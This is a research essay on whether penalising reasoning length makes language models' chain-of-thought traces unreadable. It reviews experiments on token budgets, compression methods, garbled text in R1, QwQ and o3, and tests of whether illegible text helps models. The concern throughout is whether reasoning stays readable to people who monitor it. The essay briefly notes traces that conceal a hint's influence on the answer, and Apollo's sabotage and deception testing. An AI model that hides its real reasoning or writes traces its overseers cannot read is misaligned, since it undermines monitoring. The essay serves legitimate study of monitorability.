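| gpt-oss-120b | Under a tenth of DeepSeek-R1-0528's tokens on the apple problem | Clipped but easy to follow |
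| Claude Opus 4 | Fewest reasoning tokens on Nous Research's logic puzzles | Readers describe Claude traces as close to ordinary English |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 30% fewer thinking tokens than GPT-5.1-Codex for equal results | Possibly fewer odd words than GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Fewer tokens than any earlier model, according to OpenAI | Far more foreign words than GPT-5 |
| Newer DeepSeek and Qwen models (2025) | More tokens than their predecessors | Mostly readable, according to nostalgebraist |

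Token use and readability show no consistent relationship across these models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses among the fewest tokens of any model measured, yet its traces are readable. Nous Research found that OpenAI's models already used exceptionally few tokens on math problems at the time of o1, before the strange vocabulary became conspicuous in o3. Claude Opus 4's traces were short and had a reputation for clarity, although customers in 2025 could see only summaries of its reasoning.

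OpenAI reported that both coding models in the middle of the table used fewer tokens, but their traces seem to have changed in opposite ways. It advertised significantly better token efficiency for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, a new coding model built for long-running tasks* gives the figure as 30% on a software-engineering benchmark. If METR's tentative observation is correct, that model's traces also became less strange. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* says that the next model in the table achieved its coding results "with fewer tokens than any prior model", but that model had the surge in language mixing.

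GPT-5.3-Codex is thus the best single case for the token-saving explanation, since a word in another language can sometimes take fewer tokens than its English equivalent. But if each of the 110 non-Latin tokens in a 20,000-token trace replaced two English ones, they would have shortened the trace by only about half a percent. Apollo also found that foreign words were more common in repetitive loops, where the model is wasting tokens, which fits poorly with the idea that it learned to use them to save tokens.

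These comparisons have serious weaknesses, because length and readability were rarely measured on the same tasks or against the same baseline. The 30% saving for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is relative to GPT-5.1-Codex, while METR compared the model's language with GPT-5's. OpenAI counted GPT-5.3-Codex's tokens on coding benchmarks, while Apollo was testing for sabotage and deception. A more capable model can also use fewer tokens because it needs fewer steps, without writing each step more densely.

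Token counts can be misleading. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest it had ever used, because the interface it used to run the model made its software consume more tokens per action. An unusually efficient model could therefore look inefficient, and METR warns against comparing absolute token usage between models. Nous Research found that some providers reported only the tokens in the summary of a trace, while others reported more reasoning tokens than the entire response contained, so it relied mainly on the total for each response. Its sample was also small, with five knowledge questions, six math problems and a handful of logic puzzles.

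Trace length also depends on where a model does its thinking. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning budget made no difference to its score on a set of very hard math problems but did matter on another math test. Epoch thinks this is probably because its setup for the harder problems let the model work over many turns, which could make up for a short trace. A developer could therefore shorten the trace by moving work elsewhere, without compressing the text that remains.

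Nous Research found that OpenAI's large advantage in token efficiency was specific to math and mostly disappeared on logic puzzles. If efficiency training produced o3's odd words, they should appear most often on tasks where OpenAI's models save the most tokens, such as math. The published word frequencies are for science questions and alignment tests, so they don't test this prediction.

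## Does penalising length make the text unreadable?

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of a length penalty, because developers change many other things from one model to the next. Researchers can measure it better by training copies of one open model under different pressures and reading what each copy writes. In these experiments, which have mostly used small models, pressure to be brief has led to shorthand, shortcuts and missing reasoning much more readily than to unreadable text.

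### Token budgets, randomness and rewarded divergence

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an attempt to make a model reason illegibly so that researchers could study the result. The researchers, who worked in SPAR, a mentorship program for AI safety research, trained two small models on math problems. DeepSeek had distilled both models from R1, and they had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers varied the randomness of the models' writing, the penalty for departing from the base model, and a token budget. Another language model, Grok 4 Fast, rated legibility from 0 to 100.

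In the budget experiments, each prompt stated a number of tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost reward for missing it in either direction.

| Budget | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens on some problems, 500 on others | 8,000 | About 270 tokens on the 10-token problems, with 86.5% correct |
| 50 tokens on every problem | About 30,000 | Close to 50 tokens, with almost no useful reasoning |
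| Gradually reduced | 30,000 | About 180 tokens, with accuracy down to 47% from a peak of 80% |

Accuracy fell before legibility did. One of the 50-token problems asks by how many meters runner A beats runner B over 200 meters, if A takes 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds. B therefore takes 25 seconds, runs 8 meters a second and is 56 meters behind when A finishes. The model wrote that the speeds and the difference in times were known and that the result was 14 meters, then repeated the result. Every sentence is clear, but the trace contains no calculation. When the budget was reduced gradually, the reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent.

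The strange text came from pressure towards randomness, not from penalising length. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A token that is 10,000 times as likely as another at T = 1 is only about 464 times as likely at T = 1.5, so unlikely tokens appear much more often. When the researchers trained at 1.5 and added a small bonus for unpredictable text, several runs filled up with odd tokens while accuracy held steady or rose. On the same grade-school problems, they saw little or no such text at 1.3 or without the bonus.

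In one problem from these runs, Carrie wants an $800 phone, can trade in her old one for $240, and earns $80 a week. The model's sentences were interrupted by fragments of programming code and text in several unrelated scripts, but it still subtracted 240 from 800 in plain English, divided by 80 and got 7 weeks. In a longer run on about 64,000 problems, a temperature of 1.5 was enough to produce nonsense without the bonus, and the model still wrote some occasionally when later sampled at a temperature of 1.

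Rewarding the model for departing from its base model also produced nonsense, usually after a correct solution. One response solved a scheduling problem and then repeated the characters "!$" for hundreds of tokens. Repetition was presumably the easiest way to differ from the base model, since it didn't interfere with the answer, but it made the response longer. At a temperature of 0.3, models trained with the same kind of reward often stayed fully legible.

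The researchers concluded that token budgets may be relatively safe. Their evidence is limited, because people who expect unreadable shorthand expect it when a model compresses its reasoning heavily and keeps its accuracy, and the researchers never got a model to do both. They acknowledge that larger models or better reward functions might make this possible.

A commenter on the SPAR study reported that pressure to write more had produced gibberish. The commenter was training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, and its reasoning traces kept shrinking because the task was too hard for it. Rewarding the model for staying within 400 tokens of a 600-token target produced normal reasoning. With a target of 1,000 and a tolerance of 200, the language became strange, and with a target of about 1,600 it became complete gibberish. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only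 an anecdote, but it suggests that a model forced to write more than it can usefully say may add nonsense to reach the required length.

### A penalty on correct answers

Two other researchers tested a penalty closer to the ones developers have described. They applied Arora and Zanette's formula, which penalises length only in correct answers, to Qwen3-4B on 2,400 math problems, with eight attempts at each. Their most compressed version wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original. With the penalty strength at 0.4, accuracy on a 2025 competition exam held up. They noticed no degenerate text during the project, but they didn't score legibility separately.

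The side effects they did find mostly concerned how carefully the model worked. In one test, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant". The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time, but after training with the penalty, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, it had judged whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. A reader could still follow this reasoning and see the shortcut.

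On a coding task, the shortened model had to move one function and return the whole program. It made the change correctly but often stopped before copying out the rest. When the researchers reordered the program so that a later part also needed editing, performance recovered fully. They describe this as a nuanced kind of laziness, because the model left out only text that already existed.

The model trained with the penalty also gave curt refusals more often, and refusals with an explanation less often, on 2,500 prompts involving fraud or deception. But on 100 ordinary conversations, a judge found its answers about as confused, hostile and informative as those of a model trained without the penalty.

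One surprising side effect was that the models' reasoning traces became more faithful. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The more a model had shortened its math reasoning, the more often its trace gave the hint as a reason for switching. Shorter traces explain only part of this increase, since about 59% of it remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

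Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite, but they searched the traces for words such as "professor". A trace passes that search even if the model mentions the professor and then hides the hint's influence by claiming to reason independently. The newer test required the model to state in the trace that its answer depended on the hint. Neither test measured readability, but the results show that a length penalty can change the content of a trace in either direction, depending on what the researcher counts.

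### What Xiaomi's method removed

The best evidence that a length penalty changes a model's style comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Xiaomi and Peking University, penalized length only on problems that a model had solved in every attempt. Responses up to the median length had no penalty. Above the median, the penalty rose with length, up to a full point for the longest response.

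The four correct responses in the earlier example, of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 7,000 tokens, have a median length of 3,500. Under the Xiaomi method, the two shortest each get a reward of 1, the 4,000-token response gets 0.86 and the longest gets 0. Arora and Zanette's formula would give the 2,000-token response a higher reward than the 3,000-token one. The Xiaomi method rewards them equally, but the pressure to be brief continues because the median falls as the model learns to write less.

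The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, MiMo-7B-RL, on 113,000 math problems. They report cuts of 20 to 40% "with comparable or higher accuracy". On the competition problems they used for testing, the price rose with the size of the cut:

| Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 18.8% | 0.3 |
| 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 37.5% | 2.7 |

Although the model was trained to be brief only on math, its responses on other kinds of task also became 22 to 35% shorter. Its accuracy on coding problems rose by 3.7 points, because about 18% of its programs had previously run past the length limit and now fit within it.

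Some of the lost text was hesitation. Li and colleagues counted transition words in the output of a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and found that "but" made up a smaller share of the tokens that remained. The model also moved to a "telegraphic" style. One of their examples is "cosine even, sine odd", which is readable to anyone who remembers that cosine is an even function and sine an odd one.

The researchers then removed the penalty and trained for accuracy alone, and the style largely went back to fuller sentences. They repeated the cycle and saw the same pattern. Because the shorthand appeared with the penalty and faded without it both times, the penalty very probably caused it. However, the researchers judged the style by reading examples and counted only the transition words.

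Most of the token savings faded too. The first round of compression made the Qwen model's responses 21% shorter, but after the accuracy training that followed, they were only 10% shorter than at the start. After the second cycle they were 3% shorter, and accuracy was more than a point higher than at the start. Responses to the easiest problems stayed short, so the model seems to have kept the reductions that didn't hurt its accuracy. A developer who ends training with an accuracy phase would release a model that writes less clipped prose than it did halfway through, but would also lose most of the token savings.

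*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also found that shortening responses removed less useful text first. Training cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses from about 3,700 tokens to between 1,600 and 2,000, and the passages that a tool called TokenProbe identified as most useful made up a growing share of the remaining text. TokenProbe also guided the training, so some of this increase is built into the method. The measure also doesn't show whether a person could follow the denser text.

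When Li and colleagues kept compressing for too long, every model they tried collapsed into giving wrong answers with no reasoning, rather than writing gibberish. The length penalty applies only to problems that a model always solves, so a model can avoid it by answering incorrectly. A harsher variant that cut responses off at the target length did produce a meaningless repeated pattern in many outputs. But training had become unstable and responses were longer on average, so the pattern was not a compressed code.

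### Abbreviations that save nothing

DeepSeek trained V3.2, a much larger model, with both a length penalty and a language-consistency reward. 1a3orn gave it logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Its sentences became more clipped as a trace went on, at every temperature 1a3orn tried.

In one trace the model drew up a list of short names for the animals. If it had learned to abbreviate in order to save tokens, the short names should take fewer of them:

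| Word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

The four names together take 4 tokens written in full and 6 abbreviated. When 1a3orn wrote out the short names in a 92-token passage from the model, the passage shrank to 89 tokens.

Writing "Dg" saves a person a keystroke, but such abbreviations don't help a model whose penalty counts tokens. 1a3orn therefore takes them as further evidence that V3.2 was imitating human notes. A length penalty could still have encouraged the imitation, because a hurried style that leaves out verbs and articles uses fewer tokens overall. The model would then have adopted the useless abbreviations as part of that style.

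However, one passage can't show how common this is. A difference of three tokens is also too small for training to correct. Under Arora and Zanette's formula, with the numbers from the earlier example, it would change the reward by less than 0.0001. DeepSeek's exact penalty may differ, but the abbreviations could easily persist even though they waste a few tokens. They show that training had not optimized this habit, but longer training or a stronger penalty might still change habits that are more frequent and waste more tokens. 1a3orn also had no copy of V3.2 trained without the penalty, which would show how much of the clipped style appears without it.

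The occasional Chinese words in V3.2's English could also have appeared without a length penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language-consistency reward. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding it kept the model to one language and left its math performance about the same, but made it slightly worse at coding. R1's published rewards contain no length penalty.

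In early experiments without any language constraint, models from the French developer Mistral also mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, but the text was still coherent, according to *Magistral* (2025). Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when a response kept to one language. These changes kept mixing to a minimum without hurting performance. Mistral also penalised length, but only near the maximum length.

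### How much readable text can save

If abbreviating words is a poor way to save tokens, a length penalty should push models toward other ways of shortening their reasoning. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) compared 31 instructions telling models how to write their reasoning. The table shows the average response length and accuracy on 500 university-level math problems.

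| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 586 tokens, 81% | 324 tokens, 81% | 552 tokens, 74% |
| Be concise | 415 tokens, 80% | 227 tokens, 78% | 443 tokens, 77% |
| Use only bullet points | 185 tokens, 75% | 167 tokens, 76% | 194 tokens, 70% |
| Don't use proper grammar | 189 tokens, 79% | 173 tokens, 77% | 217 tokens, 68% |
| Abbreviate words | 276 tokens, 74% | 220 tokens, 77% | 327 tokens, 70% |
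| Respond in Chinese | 326 tokens, 75% | 311 tokens, 76% | 363 tokens, 74% |

Abbreviation produced the hardest text to read in this table, such as "Slvng fr rdr f Z18" for "solving for order of Z18", yet all three models used more tokens when abbreviating than when ignoring grammar. Bullet points saved about as many tokens as ignoring grammar did, and Chinese saved fewer than either.

Across all 31 instructions, accuracy depended much more on the length of the reasoning than on its form. Lee and colleagues explain this with what they call token complexity. For each question and model there is a threshold, τ, and

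the answer is correct if and only if length ≥ τ

On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses were right when they were longer than about 53 tokens and wrong when they were shorter, except under two of the instructions. Across whole sets of questions, such thresholds correctly classified 90 to 97% of responses as right or wrong. That figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the researchers fitted each threshold to the same responses they tested it on.

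If the hypothesis holds, the lowest average length a model can reach without losing accuracy is the average threshold of the questions it can solve. Suppose three questions have thresholds of 20, 50 and 200 tokens, and a model writes 300 on each. Shortening each response to its threshold would reduce the average from 300 to 90 tokens without any change in style. Lee and colleagues estimate that responses could be shortened this way by a factor of 2.6 to 11, depending on the model and the problems. Asking a model to be concise shortened them by a factor of at most 1.5.

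No model could achieve the full saving, since it would need every threshold in advance. But the estimate does show that a model could save many tokens by writing less on easy questions, without using denser language. A length penalty rewards this as well as denser language. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that τ doesn't depend on how a model writes. That held roughly for ordinary styles in 2024 models that were following instructions. Reinforcement learning could teach a model a denser style that lowers the thresholds, and the study can't rule this out.

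A small experiment with newer methods also found that most of the token savings were possible while keeping the prose readable. In *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), researchers rewrote the earlier reasoning from ten partly finished DeepSeek tasks in different styles and let the model continue three times from each version. They compared the results with those from a baseline version of the same history.

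| Style of the earlier reasoning | Median change in later reasoning |
|---|---|
| Relaxed prose | −24.5% |
| Compact full sentences | −27.0% |
| Telegraphic | −30.1% |
| Ultra-telegraphic | −37.4% |

The model solved every task under every style. Relaxed prose already gave about two-thirds of the largest saving. Differences between neighboring styles were small compared with the noise, and the styles fell entirely in the expected order in only 6 of 30 comparisons. If a model writes less after reading brief notes, its own clipped sentences could lead it to write more of them, which may help explain why V3.2's traces become terser as they proceed. However, the experiment measured the length of the later reasoning, not its style.

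Very dense notation can also confuse the models meant to use it. *Telegraph English* (2026) describes a system that rewrites prompts in short lines with about 40 logical symbols, aiming for a fifth of the original length. Its designers allow at most three symbols in a row, because longer chains in early versions "became opaque even to GPT-4". GPT-4 had not been trained on the notation, and a model that had might handle longer chains. But a model that starts from human text would perform worse with the denser notation before it could gain any advantage from it.

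### A single token for a whole phrase

Developers can also save tokens by changing the vocabulary. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) noticed that reasoning models repeat stock phrases such as "Wait, hold on" and "let us verify", and that the rest of such a phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. They turned 250 of the most common phrases in each model's traces into single tokens, which they call supertokens, and fine-tuned the model to use them.

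Traces became 8.1% shorter on average across three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of the models on the same data without the new tokens, traces stayed about as long as before, so the new tokens caused the shortening. The effect on accuracy was inconclusive in 11 of 15 combinations of model and test. In the other four, accuracy clearly stayed within 2 points in three and clearly fell in one.

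A supertoken, which replaces several tokens with one, is still readable because the software that turns tokens into text always converts it to the same words. A reader sees "Wait, hold on" whether the model used one token or four. The existing vocabulary already does this with words like "Dog", which is one token rather than three. A trace could therefore use fewer tokens without any change to its text. Supertokens don't prevent semantic drift, however. Later training could still give "Wait, hold on" a meaning readers wouldn't recognise, as it could with any other phrase.

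With 1,000 merges and no restriction on which tokens could combine, the researchers could have encoded existing traces in about 28% fewer tokens. They expected merges that weren't natural phrases to generalize poorly, so they excluded them, which reduced the saving to about 10%. The excluded merges would also have decoded into the original text, so readability did not limit the saving.

A token can carry about 17 bits. In the same study, the tokens in ordinary reasoning by one model, QwQ-32B, carried an average of 1.27 bits outside the merged phrases, given everything before them. An ideal code could in principle store the same text in less than a tenth of the tokens. But a person would need the model's own probabilities to decode it, and the model would have far fewer steps to compute its answer.

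Zhao and colleagues list seven other methods, most with larger reported savings, and mark all of them as losing interpretability. That category is too broad to show whether the text is still readable. Five of the seven remove or rewrite steps, so a reader may still understand what remains. The other two replace text with internal representations that nobody can read directly.

In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model to reason in abstract tokens that don't stand for any words. During reinforcement learning, the model came to use a few of these tokens very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. This shows that training can build a working private vocabulary when developers supply tokens with no prior meaning and teach the model to use them. In the length-penalty experiments, every token already had a use in human text, and no such vocabulary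 appeared.

### From small models to frontier training

The experiments with length penalties were much shorter than the training they are supposed to represent. The Qwen3-4B experiments mostly ran for 100 training steps, and the Xiaomi team's repeated compression phases each lasted 10 to 20. In the earlier invented example, the shortened phrase needed about 1,000 updates to take over, and after 100 it would have made up only 2.7% of uses. A researcher reading a few dozen traces at that point would probably not notice it.

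The SPAR and Qwen3-4B researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, which saves computing power but limits how far a model can change. Their models had already learned readable reasoning from larger ones. If nostalgebraist is right that a good starting point keeps later reasoning legible, these experiments were likely to have reassuring results. Neither group trained a second generation of models on the first generation's shortened reasoning, so they couldn't detect whether reasoning becomes less readable with each generation.

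The tasks were also narrow. Most of the training used math problems with a single correct answer, where much of the reasoning is done in numbers and there is little room for private words. Frontier models also train on long agentic tasks, and Meta saw gibberish increase on those late in training. An agent that works on a program for hours has many more recurring situations to name and more reason to refer back to its own notes. V3.2 is closer in size to frontier models, but 1a3orn tested it on logic puzzles, which have the same limitation.

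Capability could matter most. Under heavy pressure to shorten their reasoning, small models started getting answers wrong or stopped reasoning while their text was still readable. An unreadable shorthand would earn more reward only if the model could use it without making more mistakes. A larger model might be able to do that, or it might use its extra ability to skip steps and keep writing plain English.

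## Does unreadable text help the model reach the answer?

A length penalty rewards a model for leaving out text it doesn't need. If garbled text doesn't help the model reach correct answers, this pressure should gradually remove it. If the text does help, removing it would lose more reward than it gained, and the pressure might preserve it or favor an even denser version. Even a little help would be enough to keep the text. In the earlier example, there would be no net pressure to remove a 250-token loop if doing so lost as few as 1 in 300 correct answers.

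Two problems weaken the best-known test, by Arun Jose, which seemed to show that models depend heavily on text that people can't read. Some of the data came from a badly configured model, as Jose has since accepted, and the test removed much more than the unreadable words.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Four of 1a3orn's explanations for odd text matter most here. The text could be a new language that lets the model think more efficiently. It could be a spandrel, a useless habit that training reinforced because it happened to accompany successful answers. The model could be clearing its context by writing nonsense until a failed approach is far enough back to lose its influence. Or the language could have drifted without becoming more efficient.

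| Explanation | If someone deletes the odd text | Under a length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New language | Accuracy falls a lot | The text stays and may get denser |
| Spandrel | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all | The text gradually disappears |
| Clearing the context | Accuracy falls somewhat | The text stays if it helps more than it costs |
| Drift | Accuracy falls if the words still carry reasoning | No effect unless the new usage changes the length |

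1a3orn made the first three predictions about deletion, and the other entries follow from the definitions. If drift has made "lantern" mean "total", deleting "lantern" loses information, but replacing it with "total" should do no harm.

Other signs could help. Text that clears the context should come in long blocks, as in one trace where o3 repeated a few words more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the question. It should also be rarer in models that can call tools, because a tool call is another way to get unstuck. A new language should follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, as human languages do. Under this law, the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/(r + b)^a, where a and b are constants. But 1a3orn thinks the law results from very general principles, so other kinds of text might follow it too.

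Spandrels are possible because outcome-based training gives credit to a whole attempt. Suppose a model tries a hard problem eight times and gets two right, and one of the two happens to contain a meaningless loop. If each attempt is scored against the average of the other seven, a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29, and a correct one gets 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, which applies to the loop as much as to the reasoning around it.

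This luck should cancel out over many problems, because a useless loop also appears in failed attempts. A length penalty discourages the loop more consistently, but only by about 0.003 per correct answer in the earlier example, so luck could outweigh it for a long time on hard problems. When the model always solves a problem, every attempt earns the same credit for correctness, so only length matters. If garbled text is a spandrel, it should therefore last longest on hard problems.

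### Jose's study of 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose gave 14 models the GPQA Diamond science questions without the usual answer choices. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

Jose divided each trace into blocks of about 5,000 characters, and GPT-4o graded how illegible each block was. A block graded 1 is easy to read, one graded 3 contains some condensed text, and one graded above 5 is hard to monitor. One of R1's traces, on how many products a chemical reaction could have, went from 1 to 8. A block graded 5 contained the phrase "the benz Sibelius", apparently in place of the chemical name "benzyne". In the last block, unrelated words and fragments surrounded the answer, 2.

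R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsense, although Jose later estimated that about half of R1's and QwQ's traces were fairly legible. Qwen3 sometimes did too, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on clean traces in two stages. Only the Claude models stayed legible throughout. DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose concluded that reinforcement learning had probably caused the problem.

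Traces usually started readable and got worse, but the models returned to coherent prose for their final answers. Harder questions produced more illegible reasoning, even after Jose adjusted for trace length. The conference abstract says that larger models trained in the same way tended to be less legible, but Jose's online account says that legibility was mostly unrelated to size.

To test whether the models needed the illegible text, Jose cut each QwQ trace at the first block that scored 6 or higher. He gave the readable beginning to another copy of the model, closed the reasoning section, and made the model answer immediately. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports in its abstract that cutting traces at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%. Jose's online account gives a 36% increase in wrong answers. If both figures are relative changes and every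 answer is either right or wrong, they are compatible, with accuracy falling from about 40% to 19% and wrong answers rising from about 60% to 81%.

Jose also tested whether illegible reasoning worked better than ordinary reasoning. He sampled 100 attempts from QwQ on each question and checked whether the more legible traces were more likely to reach the right answer. They were on some questions, but on others they were less likely to. The average correlation between legibility and correctness was close to zero, at 0.061.

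This is good evidence that the illegible text isn't a superior private language, which should have made the illegible attempts more successful. It is weaker evidence that the text was useless. If QwQ tends to write nonsense when an attempt is already going badly, the nonsense could help a little even if illegible attempts succeed no more often on average. Length could also distort the comparison. A commenter on Jose's study gave QwQ complete traces and sampled several answers from each. The more illegible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

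Jose's own explanation, which he calls "vestigial reasoning", is close to the spandrel hypothesis. He thinks the odd tokens contain no reasoning but may trigger steps inside the network where useful reasoning happens. If he is right, removing the tokens would hurt the model even though a reader could learn nothing from them. Jose expects that training a model to write legibly would reduce its performance only slightly, and cites Claude as evidence. He notes, however, that Claude may have had less reinforcement learning for long reasoning than its competitors. He also warns that such training could make traces look better without making them more informative.

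### The badly configured host

nostalgebraist's rerun of the R1 test used Jose's code and changed only the hosting company. The table compares the original data with the new results in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
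| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The original paper reported that 29.4% of traces were highly illegible, but nostalgebraist could not reproduce that figure from Jose's files. With the new host, no trace scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The grader criticized those three mostly for awkward chemical notation and repetition. Both hosts seem to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so a difference in precision probably doesn't explain the gap.

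The accuracy figures matter more than the technical details of the hosts. In the original data, 42 of the 60 most illegible traces ended in a wrong answer. If the original host had been running R1 properly and the new one had damaged it, R1's answers should have been worse with the new host. But on the questions with the most illegible traces, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with the original host and 48% with the new one. Part of that gap may come from the choice of questions, since nostalgebraist used the original responses both to select them and to calculate the 78% error rate. However, R1 also did better with the new host on the whole test.

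*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes difficulty getting open models to reason illegibly, as well as the limits of using a language model to judge legibility. The researcher who wrote it also reported, in a comment on Jose's study, that different graders gave inconsistent scores and might be counting Chinese words as illegible even when they made sense. Such scores could identify traces worth reading, but the researcher doubted that they were precise enough to show whether illegible text helped the model reach the answer.

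Jose found the rerun convincing and replied that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He had relied on hosts' labels for their versions of R1 and thought he should have tested how well each version performed. He had also heard that the grader gave some legible traces high scores because they were hard to follow. In retrospect, he thought a blog post about some of the results would have been more appropriate.

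He still found the truncation and correlation results interesting. They came from QwQ, which he thought was less sensitive to the choice of host, though he was not confident of this. He also pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model reach the answer even if legible reasoning would have helped more. nostalgebraist agreed, and had only meant that the garbled text was no better than legible text R1 could have written. nostalgebraist suspects the garbled text didn't help at all, but the rerun did not test that.

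The R1 scores are therefore poor evidence of how reinforcement learning changes a model's writing. For the same reason, comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 isolates the effect of training less well than it seemed to.

### What deleting text can prove

Even if QwQ was running properly, Jose's test removed everything after the first bad block, including any clear reasoning that followed. Consider the robe problem again, with nonsense added to an invented trace:

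> The robe takes 2 bolts of blue. Lantern lantern. White is half of that, so 1 bolt. Lantern. The total is 3.

Cutting this trace before the first "lantern" removes most of the calculation along with the nonsense, so a model that had to answer at that point would probably do worse whether or not the nonsense helped. When a commenter raised this objection, Jose repeated the test with blocks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller blocks locate the start of the illegible text more precisely, but the cut still removes everything after it.

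The commenter suggested deleting only the meaningless words and expected little loss of performance. Jose replied that even good models have trouble identifying those words. One badly garbled passage from R1 contained the correct answer, three, but a version of Claude that he asked to explain the passage said only that it was confused.

Readable text is also an imperfect guide to which reasoning steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues define a step's importance as the change in expected reward from including it, and estimate this by sampling many continuations. Capable language models could partly judge a step's importance from its text, doing somewhat better than a simple baseline. Deleting all the words that look useless would therefore probably remove some useful ones.

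Even if a model's odd words are edited out carefully, the model may perform badly without them, because it has always seen them and the trace no longer looks like anything it met in training. Caleb Biddulph, who came up with the idea of vestigial reasoning, gives an example from an earlier experiment with a model that judged loan applications. When the model had to answer immediately, its performance fell from 99.5% to 81.3%. Biddulph thinks the unfamiliar situation just confused the model. He used "vestigial" to mean that the tokens were useless, and he doubts that they trigger any useful thinking.

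A fall that large could be mistaken for evidence that the text carried reasoning. A deletion test therefore gives a clear result only when accuracy stays the same, which shows that the model did not need the deleted text. If accuracy falls, the text may have contained reasoning or served as a cue, or the edit itself may have disrupted the model.

Biddulph proposes retraining the model before testing it. Researchers would sample traces from the original model, delete the illegible tokens, and fine-tune the model on the edited traces with the original answers. They could also replace the illegible tokens with dots, which would remove the words but keep the extra passes through the network. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* suggests a similar test, credited to Fabien Roger, in which researchers train the base model on edited and unedited traces and compare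 the results. Together, the two proposals would produce three versions of the model, trained on the original traces, traces with deletions, and traces with dots.

| Performance after retraining | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| All three versions do equally well | The model can do without the odd text |
| Deletions hurt, but dots do not | The extra computation helped, and the words did not matter |
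| Deletions and dots both hurt | The words carried information or served as cues |

Equal performance after retraining would not prove that the text was useless in the original model, because the model might have learned to do the same work elsewhere. But retraining makes the test more relevant to pressure to use fewer tokens, because a length penalty also gives a model time to adjust as the text disappears. The relevant question is whether the model can learn to do without the text, not how badly it performs when someone suddenly removes it.

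Another commenter gave a 90% chance that deleting the illegible content and retraining would reduce performance by no more than 3% on any model in Jose's study. Jose, who had wanted to run this experiment but hadn't, expected a fall of more than 3% for models whose traces were on average at least as illegible as o3's. These predictions differ by much less than the 53% in the abstract suggests. The difference could still affect which text a length penalty removes, since even a 1% loss of accuracy would be enough to preserve a 250-token passage in the earlier example.

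### Showing o3 its own words

One user informally tested whether the unusual words in o3's reasoning mean anything to the model. The user asked o3 to invent a new kind of sudoku and scattered "disclaim", "marinade", "vantage" and similar words through the request. o3 carried out the request without mentioning them. When the user inserted unrelated words such as "glitch" and "quantum" instead, o3 commented on them. The user suspected that the unusual words were a kind of padding that slightly changed the model's internal state but had no meaning of their own.

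Another participant repeated the test with less striking results. When given the same request with "glitch" and "quantum", o3 mentioned only a "glitchy feel", which is a plausible theme for a puzzle. When given "renounce", "sauce" and other near-synonyms of its own odd words, it referred briefly to one and misread it. Training also exposes chatbots to a lot of stray text, which they usually do best to ignore. And users saw only a summary of o3's reasoning, so the summary could have left out a comment on the words.

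The user who ran the first test later found evidence against pure padding. In one set of published traces, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" came in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Padding with no grammar would presumably appear alongside more varied words. But the phrase might also be a spandrel, since training can reinforce a whole sequence of words by accident.

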